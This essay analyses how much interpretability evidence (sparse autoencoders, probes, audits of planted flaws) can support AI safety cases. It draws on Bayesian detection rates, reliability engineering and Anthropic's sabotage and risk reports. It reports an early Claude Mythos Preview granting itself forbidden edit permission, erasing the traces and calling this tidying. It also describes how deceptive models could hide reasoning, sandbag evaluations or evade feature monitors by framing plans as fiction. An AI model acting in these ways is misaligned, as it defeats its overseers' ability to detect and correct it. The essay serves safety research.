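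Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them. Given a description, a second model acting as judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is good evidence that the descriptions carry information, but precision, the share of passages picked out that really activate the neuron, depends on how often the neuron fires. If the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, and the neuron fires on 1% of passages in ordinary use, then among 10,000 passages the judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly pick out 495 others, for a precision of only 16%. Random text is also an easy comparison for a label such as "intends to mislead", which should apply to lies but not to jokes, fiction or honest mistakes.

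Tigges and colleagues also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They focused on strong activations because the weak ones seem to matter little. Removing the weakest 92.2% at each step raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. But an average over ordinary text could hide a large effect on a rare, dangerous behaviour.

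A label can describe when a neuron fires but miss what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to output "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. The neuron's automatic description does not mention John. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases, so at least in that model, better descriptions of what each neuron contributes may fix many such errors.

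Sparse autoencoders also have a problem that Barez and colleagues call feature absorption. Training encourages a sparse autoencoder to use few features at a time, so a specific feature may take over from a general one. This is why a "starts with S" feature can stay off for the word "short". Similarly, a feature labelled "deception" might not fire on tax fraud if tax fraud has its own feature. Analysts who write the label from the texts that activate the feature most strongly would never see this gap, because the feature fired on every text they read. They would need to collect examples of deception independently and count how many the feature misses.

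The reconstruction error is hard to turn into a miss rate. A score of 0.7 means that an autoencoder explains 70% of the variance, not that it captures 70% of the model's mechanisms. Suppose a hidden trigger is active on one token in a million and, when active, contributes as much squared variation as a typical token has in total. Leaving it out would lower the score by only about 0.000001, so even an autoencoder that explained 99% of the variance could miss it completely.

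### What a clean search is worth

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 models, 5% contain a dangerous mechanism. A search detects the mechanism in 60% of the models that have it and wrongly reports one in 5% of the others. This means 200 of the 500 dangerous models pass, along with 9,025 of the 9,500 safe ones. Of the 9,225 models that pass, about 2.2% are therefore dangerous. Passing the search lowers the probability that a model contains a dangerous mechanism from 5% to 2.2%, which is useful but far from ruling it out.

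In general, let p be the probability before the search, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Then

probability after a clean search = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Setting f to zero gives the earlier formula for a team that examines only part of a model. The table below keeps f at 5%.

| Detection rate | After a clean search, starting from 5% | After a clean search, starting from 20% | After a positive result, starting from 5% |
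|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.5% | 18% | 14% |
| 22% | 4.1% | 17% | 19% |
| 36% | 3.4% | 14% | 27% |
| 60% | 2.2% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 49% |
| 99% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 51% |

The top row uses the best rate from the natural language autoencoder audit. The next two rows use rates close to those AuditBench reports for its hardest group of models and for chat alone, and 60% is slightly above the rate for its best tool. At any of these rates, a search that finds nothing leaves much of the original doubt in place. The remaining doubt also depends on the starting probability, which is often little more than a judgement. A positive result is far from proof, but it should prompt a closer investigation.

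A high false-positive rate also makes a clean result less informative. If the search that detects 60% of mechanisms wrongly flagged half of all safe models, a clean result would lower the probability that a model is unsafe only from 5% to 4%.

For the coding agent's whole argument to reach 95% confidence, each of the 40 claims could have at most about a 0.125% chance of being false. If a dangerous mechanism had a 5% chance of being present before the search, a claim that it is absent would meet that target only if the search detected about 97.7% of such mechanisms. Even if investigators found every planted flaw, they would need to test about 130 different flaws to be 95% confident that the detection rate was at least 97.7%, because 0.977¹³⁰ is just under 5%. AuditBench has 14 behaviours. Running the same 14 thousands of times would measure their detection rates very precisely but would reveal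 little about how often the search detects other behaviours.

### Can interpretability reliably find deceptive AI?

In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Current methods are noisy and miss things, and it is hard to measure how much they miss. A capable model might also learn to hide its intentions from them. Finding a deceptive mechanism would be strong evidence, but failing to find one could mean that analysts had overlooked it. Nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to rule one out. Nanda does not expect studying outputs to be reliable enough either, and recommends combining several imperfect defences, including interpretability.

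One reply was that analysts who understood 99.9% of a model could build a new system from only the parts they understood. One participant agreed in principle but pointed out that existing explanations covered perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Another disagreed, at least for what researchers currently mean by understanding, because a reconstruction that looks complete may carry over information that its labels do not describe. A stricter definition of understanding might solve that problem, but it is unclear whether anyone could meet it in practice, and many individually harmless parts could still be dangerous together.

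Others thought that developers don't need complete understanding and mainly need to know whether deception is high and rising from one model to the next, or low and falling. Current tools are better suited to this comparison, as the work on test awareness shows. But the comparison is only informative if the tool's miss rate stays about the same. If newer models hide deception better, measured deception could fall while actual deception rises.

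Cammarata's more optimistic reply, the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, much less of a model has to remain uninterpreted, and claims about individual neurons could become far more reliable. But the hypothesis would not settle claims that a dangerous behaviour is absent, because such a behaviour could depend on many neurons whose separate descriptions all look harmless. Analysts would also need to understand how the neurons work together.

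The other defences have also become less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved from trying to explain models completely towards monitoring and investigating specific misbehaviour. This is close to the role Nanda recommended, although part of the reason is that reading a model's outputs may no longer be enough.

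The detection rates so far support Nanda's conclusion about reliability, but that conclusion may not always hold because the tools and the agents using them are improving quickly.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a flaw from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Their results also depended on how they planted the behaviours. Their best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that learned the behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confession, probably because asking a model to continue plain text brought out what it had learned from those documents. A naturally flawed model might not have been trained on documents describing its flaw. On models that learned the behaviour from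 conversations and received the harsher training, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Natural flaws may also be easier to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confessing, while many flaws from ordinary training are accidents that the model was never taught to hide. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Natural language autoencoders showed that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. Anthropic's researchers suspected faulty training data, then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.

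In this case the tool helped explain a real flaw, and independent evidence confirmed the explanation. But the researchers already knew about the strange replies, so the case does not show how often the tool would find a flaw that nobody had noticed. A detection rate for natural flaws also cannot be calculated directly, because nobody knows how many a model has.

Until better evidence exists, a safety case should probably assume a detection rate near the bottom of the measured range, and perhaps lower for a model that might be deliberately hiding its flaws. Developers could also count the flaws found after their audits. If an audit found 12 flaws and users later found 8 more that were already present, the audit's detection rate was at most 60%, and each further discovery would lower that limit.

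## Shared causes of error: lessons from reliability engineering

If a search misses 40% of planted flaws, finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no flaws, so a developer might run several different searches. How much this helps depends on whether the searches miss the same flaws. Engineers who design backup systems for aircraft and nuclear reactors have worked on this problem for decades. They have found that supposedly independent backups can fail together far more often than one would expect from their separate failure rates.

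### Series and parallel arguments

A series system works only if every component works. A parallel system needs only one working component. For example, a hospital's power supply is parallel if any one of its three generators can run the hospital. Salako and Strigini (2013) also describe voted systems, which work if a majority of the components do.

Arguments can also be structured in series or in parallel. The coding agent's 40 claims are in series, because the argument fails if any one of them is false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, want every step of an argument to have this form, and they regard a step as fallacious or incomplete if its subclaims and warrant don't together entail the parent claim. Search methods that all look for the same mechanism are in parallel, because the mechanism goes undetected only if every method misses it. A developer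 might use both structures, with 40 claims in series and several methods in parallel supporting each claim.

Shared causes of error make a series argument more likely to hold, but they make parallel methods less useful.

Most real cases probably lie somewhere between independence and complete overlap. The beta-factor model, a standard tool in reliability engineering, covers this middle ground by assuming that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that makes all the components fail at once. The remaining failures are independent. If each of n methods misses a mechanism with probability q, then

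chance that all n miss ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

If three methods each miss 10% of mechanisms and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same mechanism 0.1% of the time. Suppose instead that a tenth of each method's misses come from a cause all three share. They will then all miss a mechanism 1% of the time because of the shared cause, and another 0.09³, or 0.07%, of the time by coincidence. The total is about 1.1%, or eleven times the independent figure.

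The table applies the same model to the 40 claims, assuming that the shared cause makes all of them false at once.

| Share of errors with a common cause | All 40 claims true (5% doubt in each) | All three methods miss (10% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 16% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 34% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 77% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 95% | 10% |

Even a small proportion of shared errors greatly weakens the parallel methods, and it hardly helps the series argument. Adding more methods doesn't solve the problem. If each method misses 10% of mechanisms and a tenth of those misses have a common cause, even a hundred methods would all miss the same 1%. To reach 99.87% confidence in one claim, three methods that each miss 10% could share only about 0.3% of their misses.

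Series and parallel diagrams also leave out accidents in which no part fails. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between components that each meet their requirements. Similarly, all 40 claims could be true and the coding agent could still be dangerous if the developer has not understood how the labelled mechanisms interact.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

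Some software engineers hoped to build very reliable systems by having several people write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on each output. If the programs fail independently, a majority will hardly ever be wrong at once. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programs written this way do fail independently.

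In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and checked the results against another program that had already been through several million tests.

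Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when we would expect about 126 if their failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Many of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. More than one remembered that three points lie on a line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so one school's teaching cannot explain them.

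Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the voting method, and three of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that the students who took part had worked too casually and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a six-program experiment at UCLA in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. Some of their own programs had failed on the same inputs because of faults that looked unrelated. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which a team that included one of the critics rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. The critics could still be right that a better process would produce fewer shared faults,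 but neither side had a controlled comparison.

The reply also reports that an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average group of three with voting failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on about one. Voting therefore made the system much more reliable, but anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of about 40.

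Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied, and their programs were only a few hundred lines long. More evidence may come soon, because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with this. If one language model writes all the versions, flaws in that model could be a shared cause of failure.

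### Cases that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on it. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

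chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

Even a few moderately hard inputs can make voting less reliable. In one of their invented examples, the average program fails on 1 input in 5,000, and no more than 10% of programmers would get any given input wrong. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would be wrong on less than one input in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, getting below that rate takes 17 programs. And if most programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong on it.

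Some hidden flaws in AI models are also harder to find than others. In the AuditBench experiments, an investigator using only chat missed a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 4 of 64 runs, but missed its deference to mistaken users in 47 of 64. If a model is equally likely to have either flaw, one run misses it about 40% of the time. At these rates, two runs on the same model both miss it about 27% of the time, more than the 16% we would get by multiplying 40% by itself.

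Using a different kind of search can help more than repeating the same one. With two methods, the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between what is hard for one method and what is hard for the other. This covariance could even be negative, and then the two methods would do better together than independent ones. In AuditBench, sparse autoencoders helped the investigator find one behaviour that it had almost always missed without them, which suggests that methods may complement each other. But Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, note that engineers are usually suspicious of claims to have designed systems with negative dependence, and that the same suspicion may apply to arguments.

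### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers sometimes support one claim with two separate lines of argument, which they call legs. Bloomfield and Littlewood give the example of protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant. One leg can rest on the quality of the design process, and the other on analysis and testing of the finished software.

They calculate how much a second leg reduces doubt when each leg has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption and leaves 10% doubt even if its assumptions are true. One leg leaves up to 19% doubt. With two legs, the doubt is at most 10.9% if both sets of assumptions are false 1% of the time, and at most 14.5% if both are false 5% of the time. If the assumptions always fail together, the second leg doesn't reduce the doubt at all. These figures are cautious because they assume that two legs with true assumptions leave as much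 doubt as one.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a more detailed model with one leg based on testing and another on a proof that the program meets its specification. The tests could mislead if the oracle that judges their results is faulty, and the proof could mislead if the specification is wrong. In one example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt that the program fails less than once in a thousand demands, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts, which assumes they are independent, would have given 1.4%.

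Even the 4.5% depends on a favourable assumption. The assessor in the example gives a 10% chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, but the chance would be 17.5% if the two errors were independent. Littlewood and Wright describe the association as positive, but the probabilities they list make it negative. Their formula would give a doubt of about 7% if the errors were independent, and about 9% if they had an equally strong positive association.

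A second leg of evidence can even lower confidence. In another example, the assessor starts with 80% confidence in the program. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. With both the tests and the proof, confidence is 96.7%, lower than with the tests alone.

This happens because the assessor starts out almost certain that the specification is right but thinks the program has only about a 1% chance of being perfect. A proof against a correct specification would expose almost any imperfect program, so the program would rarely pass. If the specification is wrong, any program passes in this model, which is a conservative assumption. A pass is therefore about 118 times as likely with a wrong specification as with a right one. After the tests alone, the chance of a wrong specification is 0.04%, and the successful proof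 raises it to 3.7%. Programs with wrong specifications are also less reliable in the model, so confidence in the program falls.

A good result lowers confidence in a claim if the result is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true, given everything else the assessor knows. Bloomfield and Littlewood's simpler calculation cannot show this effect, because its doubt about the assumptions stays the same after the results are known. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the beliefs in their example look unrealistic, and take no position on whether real experts would hold beliefs that produce the effect. They searched for the reverse case, in which adding successful tests to a successful proof lowers confidence, and found none.

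The same thing could happen with a probe. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is deceptive and has learned to keep a deception probe silent, and that otherwise it is honest. If the model is honest, there is a 90% chance that the probe raises at least one false alarm in 10,000 transcripts. If the probe raises no alarms in those transcripts, the probability that the model is deceptive rises from 5% to about 34%, so a few false alarms would have been more reassuring.

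### What interpretability claims have in common

The 40 claims about the coding agent could share a dictionary of features, a labelling model, a set of test inputs and a team of analysts. They also all concern one model, which may recognise when it is being tested. The experiments in earlier sections measured how much each of these can matter, but none measured how often several claims in one safety argument are false for the same reason.

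| What the claims share | What researchers have measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary | Dictionaries that differed only in their random seed shared 30% of their features | That one poor dictionary would make many claims false together |
| One labelling model | An autoencoder that started from deliberately false guesses scored almost as well as a normal one, though over 99% of its statements were false | That an ordinary labelling model repeats one mistake across many features |
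| One test distribution | A simplified network agreed with the original 99% or 69% of the time, depending on how heavily the test altered its activity | That many claims would fail together on the inputs the model meets in use |
| The same analysts | Using the same metric throughout reduced disagreement between analyses from 73% of pairs to 59% | That analysts with similar training make the same mistakes |
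| A model that may recognise tests | An autoencoder found signs that the model suspected a test in 26% of responses on a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations | That the mechanisms analysts observe in tests work differently in ordinary use |

The evidence about analysts is the weakest, because it measures their choice of metric, from which we can infer little about their judgement. The closest evidence about judgement comes from other fields. Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cite a study of physicists, who for more than a century were overconfident about how accurately they had measured physical constants, even though they checked each other's work.

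A model that recognises tests may be the hardest shared cause of error to remove. A developer can train a second dictionary or hire a second team, but the results would still come from the same model. If that model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, all the results could be misleading at once.

For the other shared causes, it is better to use variety to check each claim twice than to spread it across the claims. Suppose two labelling models each have a 5% chance of being so unreliable that all their labels are false, and that these chances are independent. If the developer uses one model for all 40 claims, there is a 95% chance of avoiding this problem. Using one model for the first 20 claims and the other for the rest lowers that chance to about 90%, because both must be reliable. If the developer instead runs both models on every claim and accepts a label only when they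 agree, false labels can get through in this way only if both models are unreliable, which has a 0.25% chance of happening.

This advantage again depends on independence, which is hard to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that engineers have to assess how dependent the versions are, and that this is difficult.

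Interpretability researchers could at least make a start, because their current methods miss so much that joint misses should be easy to observe. They could run several methods on the same planted flaws and publish which flaws each one missed. Suppose two methods each missed 20 of 100 flaws. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 4 of the same flaws. If they both missed 12, the beta-factor model would imply that more than half of each method's misses had a common cause.

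Showing that methods share few causes of error would take many more planted flaws. To rule out a joint miss rate of 1.1% or higher with 95% confidence, researchers would have to plant about 270 different flaws and find that at least one method caught each one.

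## How interpretability is used in published AI safety arguments

The published design closest to the coding agent's argument is a 2024 sketch by Roger Grosse, a researcher at Anthropic. Grosse wrote it about a future model that could sabotage its developer's work, and described the evidence as if Anthropic had already collected it. Anthropic's later risk reports on real models rely much less on interpretability.

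### A monitor for harmful intentions

In the sketch, researchers use a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool to break the model's activity into features. They pick out features of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, and monitor them whenever anyone uses the model, inside or outside the company. If these features fire more than a few times, the company withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. Features of medium concern, such as deception, are a problem only in some contexts, and not, for example, when the model lies as part of a party game.

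If the dictionary has no feature for harmful intentions (a false negative), the monitor cannot detect them. If analysts give that label to the wrong feature (a false positive), the monitor tracks something irrelevant. Even a correctly labelled feature can fail to activate on some harmful plans, or activate so often on harmless text that the company has to withdraw a safe model.

Still, less has to go right for this monitor than for the coding agent's 40 claims. A harmful plan might activate separate features for intent, deception and concealment, and any one of them is enough to raise an alarm. If each feature independently missed 30% of harmful plans, only 2.7% of plans would get past all three. Features from one dictionary probably miss some of the same plans, so the real figure would be higher.

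The researchers also steer the features that represent being in a test, to see whether the model behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it. Unchanged behaviour is reassuring only if the features have the right labels and the model has no other way of representing a test, which is an absence claim.

The sketch also depends on the model being unable to hide its thoughts from the monitor. The company would never train the model on the monitor's readings, so the model would have to work out unaided how to alter its own activations. Grosse considers it implausible that a model could do this, but adds that a real safety case would have to justify that claim and that it is unclear how. One reader suggested that researchers could already test this ability by asking a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, then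 checking whether more capable models do better.

To validate the whole method, a red team builds models that misbehave only in a particular context, and the researchers try to catch them. This would give a detection rate for planted flaws, which may differ from the rate for natural ones. This sketch is one of three published together, and Grosse says that none of them fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

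### Finding a feature that almost never fires

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, another interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find the features of high concern. A sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that are active in its training data. But a feature for harmful intentions must almost never be active in ordinary use, or the company would have to withdraw the model.

Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways around this. Researchers could learn the features from the model as it was before safety training and hope that they still work afterwards. They could have the model read transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write. They could also tell the model to behave badly, but a well-trained model should refuse to do anything catastrophic. Or they could perturb the model's activations until it misbehaves.

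Features of medium concern are easier to find, because harmless examples are common. For example, researchers might find a "deception" feature when a model plays a dishonest car salesman, and the same feature might fire when the model vouches for code containing a backdoor. All these approaches assume that a feature learned in one setting works in another. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could probably gather enough evidence to show that this is likely, but would find it hard to become highly confident.

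Anthropic's researchers replied that they also saw this as an open problem. They suggested that if no single feature is a good enough sign of harmful intent, a monitor could use a combination. For example, it might raise an alarm when the intent feature is active and the features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not.

Such a rule would reduce false alarms from fiction, but it requires another label to be correct. If the intent feature missed 20% of real plans and the fiction feature wrongly cancelled the alarm for 10% of the rest, the monitor would miss 28% of real plans. A model that framed its plan as a story might evade the monitor every time.

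### Opus 4 and the three pillars

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4. It defined sabotage as autonomous, misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) explains that Anthropic originally expected to build three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable enough to commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that staff would notice and stop an attempt. If each argument left 10% doubt and the three were fully independent, the combined doubt would be 0.1%.

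None of the three arguments was strong enough. Without monitoring, current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things". Bowman was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out rare cases in which something in the context makes a model act out of character. No leading developer had all the infrastructure needed for a compelling argument about control.

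The team instead listed nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model tampering with safety research or stealing its own weights (the numbers that define it). They wrote up a few dozen smaller claims, then explained how the relevant evidence fitted together for each pathway. The work took six months. As part of it, the team asked hundreds of people to say who would notice if the model did something strange and how quickly they would respond.

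Unlike the coding agent's 40 claims, these few dozen don't all have to be true. Several claims can support the same conclusion about a pathway, so the conclusion might still hold if one of them were false. The risks from the nine pathways add up, so they would have to average about 0.11% or less to keep the total below 1%. One weakness can also affect several pathways. Bowman recalls a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to be crucial in two or three of them.

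The report opens with three key claims, but they are much less separate than the original pillars. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of its actions on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The claim about goals depends partly on the claim about hiding, since a model that could deceive its testers might conceal dangerous goals.

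Three evaluations supported the claim about hiding. The first tested whether Opus 4 could complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a monitor noticing. When it could reason at length in writing, it never managed to avoid mentioning the secret task. The second tested whether it could deliberately do worse at machine learning research without a weaker model catching it. The third tested whether it could misbehave rarely enough to escape spot checks but often enough to do damage.

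All three evaluations monitored the model's written reasoning in some form, so they share a possible source of error. Anthropic acknowledged that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in that reasoning. It still thought deliberate deception very unlikely, because the model would have had to recognise the tests and decide to fake its written reasoning without writing down any of that planning. Anthropic was less sure that it had brought out the model's full ability at these tasks.

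Anthropic mostly held interpretability in reserve. When it discussed whether Opus 4 might be hiding its abilities, it said it would hope to rely somewhat more on evidence from inside the model if it had not already deployed similar ones. It used a record of ordinary behaviour to support some of what the 2024 sketch had supported with features. Anthropic also said its staff could not agree on a precise probability of catastrophe because the pathways were too poorly understood, so there was no overall probability to divide among the claims.

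The report was checked by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, which had access to all the same information, and by METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models. METR saw an unredacted version and could question staff directly. According to Bowman, both groups disagreed with parts of the report but accepted its conclusion. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also notes that Anthropic wanted the argument to cover future models within a stated scope. That narrow scope included the slightly newer Opus 4.1 but excluded Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both released before Anthropic finalised the report.

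### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, showed more plainly how one claim can depend on another. It claimed that earlier models and the incentives in training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, that the alignment assessment (a set of tests and investigations of the model's behaviour) had found no such goals, and that Opus 4.6 could not undermine that assessment. If the model could undermine the assessment, the failure to find dangerous goals would be much weaker evidence that it had none.

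METR (2026) reviewed this report twice, first the February 11 version and then a revised version it received on March 3. METR's February review (2026) drew on the public report, non-public passages, outside research and METR's own measurements of how long a task the model could complete. Those measurements are particularly useful because a reviewer who sees only the developer's evidence will probably share the developer's mistakes.

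Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of how its monitoring system had been tested. The first version had not made clear that a red team had attacked only one key component of the system. The test result was unchanged, but it now supported a narrower claim, and the larger argument needed further evidence that the other components worked.

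Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how an early version of Mythos Preview inserted code into a file to give itself permission to edit something off limits. The model then removed the traces and described the removal as innocent tidying. Using interpretability, researchers found that internal representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time.

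This evidence differs in kind from a search that finds nothing, because the researchers already had a suspicious action and used the model's internals to help interpret it. If the "concealment" label were wrong, they would still have to explain the inserted code and the missing traces.

### The eight claims of August 2026

Anthropic published its next general report on August 14, 2026, covering the period up to July 15. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report mainly covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall.

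Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers eight of the nine pathways from 2025. It drops leaks intended to harm the developer, which Anthropic had been least able to rule out for Opus 4 and had considered furthest from direct catastrophe. The argument has eight main claims, rated in words. The last column below is an inference about where evidence from inside the model could help.

| Subject of the claim | Rating | What interpretability could add |
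|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong covert capabilities in the models | Unlikely | A check on whether written reasoning matches internal activity |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Evidence of intent in observed incidents |
| 3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely | Evidence on whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low | The same, for the contexts that testers try |
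| 5. Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | Alarms based on internal activity |
| 6. Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Alarms based on internal activity |
| 7. Whether the threat modelling is complete enough | Sufficient | Very little |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Low | A search for planted triggers |

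Claims 1 to 6 concern misalignment that arises naturally and causes harm through one of the eight pathways. Anthropic divides it into three kinds: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown and context-dependent. For each kind, the calculation is roughly

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm it would cause if unchecked × chance that safeguards fail

The expected harms are then added. The first factor is high for known misalignment because Anthropic has seen examples, so the argument there relies on the other two factors. Claims 7 and 8 cover harm by other routes and deliberately engineered misalignment.

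Multiplying probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on the ones before it. This matters most for Claim 1. Anthropic defines covert capabilities as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company relies on to evaluate models and limit harm. A model that had them could both hide its misalignment from testers and get past the safeguards. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it does, the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is 10% and the chance that safeguards would fail is 90%. If it doesn't, those chances are 1% and 30%. Multiplying the overall chances of each (1.9% and 36%) gives a 0.7% chance of misalignment that the safeguards fail to stop, while the correct figure is 1.2%.

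### From "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely"

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four subclaims about unknown pervasive misalignment. It rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately harmful training, "somewhat unlikely" based on the actual training process, and "unlikely" based on the alignment assessment. Anthropic concludes from these subclaims that it is "very unlikely", a stronger rating than any of the four.

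This is reasonable if the four lines of evidence are sufficiently independent. If "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%, multiplying the four doubts gives 0.6%, but the doubt is still 20% if the lines overlap completely. The lines clearly overlap to some extent. The argument from earlier models assumes that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in them, which depends on those models being unable to hide it. The alignment assessment likewise depends on the new models being unable to hide it. Anthropic also became less confident about the argument from harmful training after a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

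Part of Claim 5 has the opposite structure. For reversible threats from internal use of its models, Anthropic argues in four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts. Many of these would probably happen where monitors could see them, the monitors would probably detect at least one, and staff would then probably prevent the catastrophe. Anthropic concludes that mitigation is "likely", the same rating it gives each step.

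If "likely" means 80% at every step, the probability that all four steps hold is only 41%. For the whole chain to reach 80%, each step would need nearly 95%. The 41% is somewhat pessimistic, because staff might also catch a model that made only one attempt. But when confidence is given on a verbal scale, readers can miss how much of it is lost along a chain, or that several arguments for one claim are assumed to be independent.

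### Taking the interpretability evidence away

None of the eight claims mentions interpretability, so removing the interpretability evidence would not remove a whole step of the argument. The argument would still have behavioural tests, monitoring, security and experience with earlier models. The report's appendix on monitoring covers automated checks of transcripts after the fact, isolated environments for training and testing, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that block actions. Most of these could work without anyone understanding the model's internals.

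Losing interpretability would probably affect Claims 1 and 3 most. Suppose the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is 5% before the alignment assessment, and the assessment detects 80% of such cases with interpretability and 60% without it. If it never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.0% with interpretability and 2.1% without it. Losing interpretability would then roughly double one term in the sum, which is serious but would not by itself overturn a low rating.

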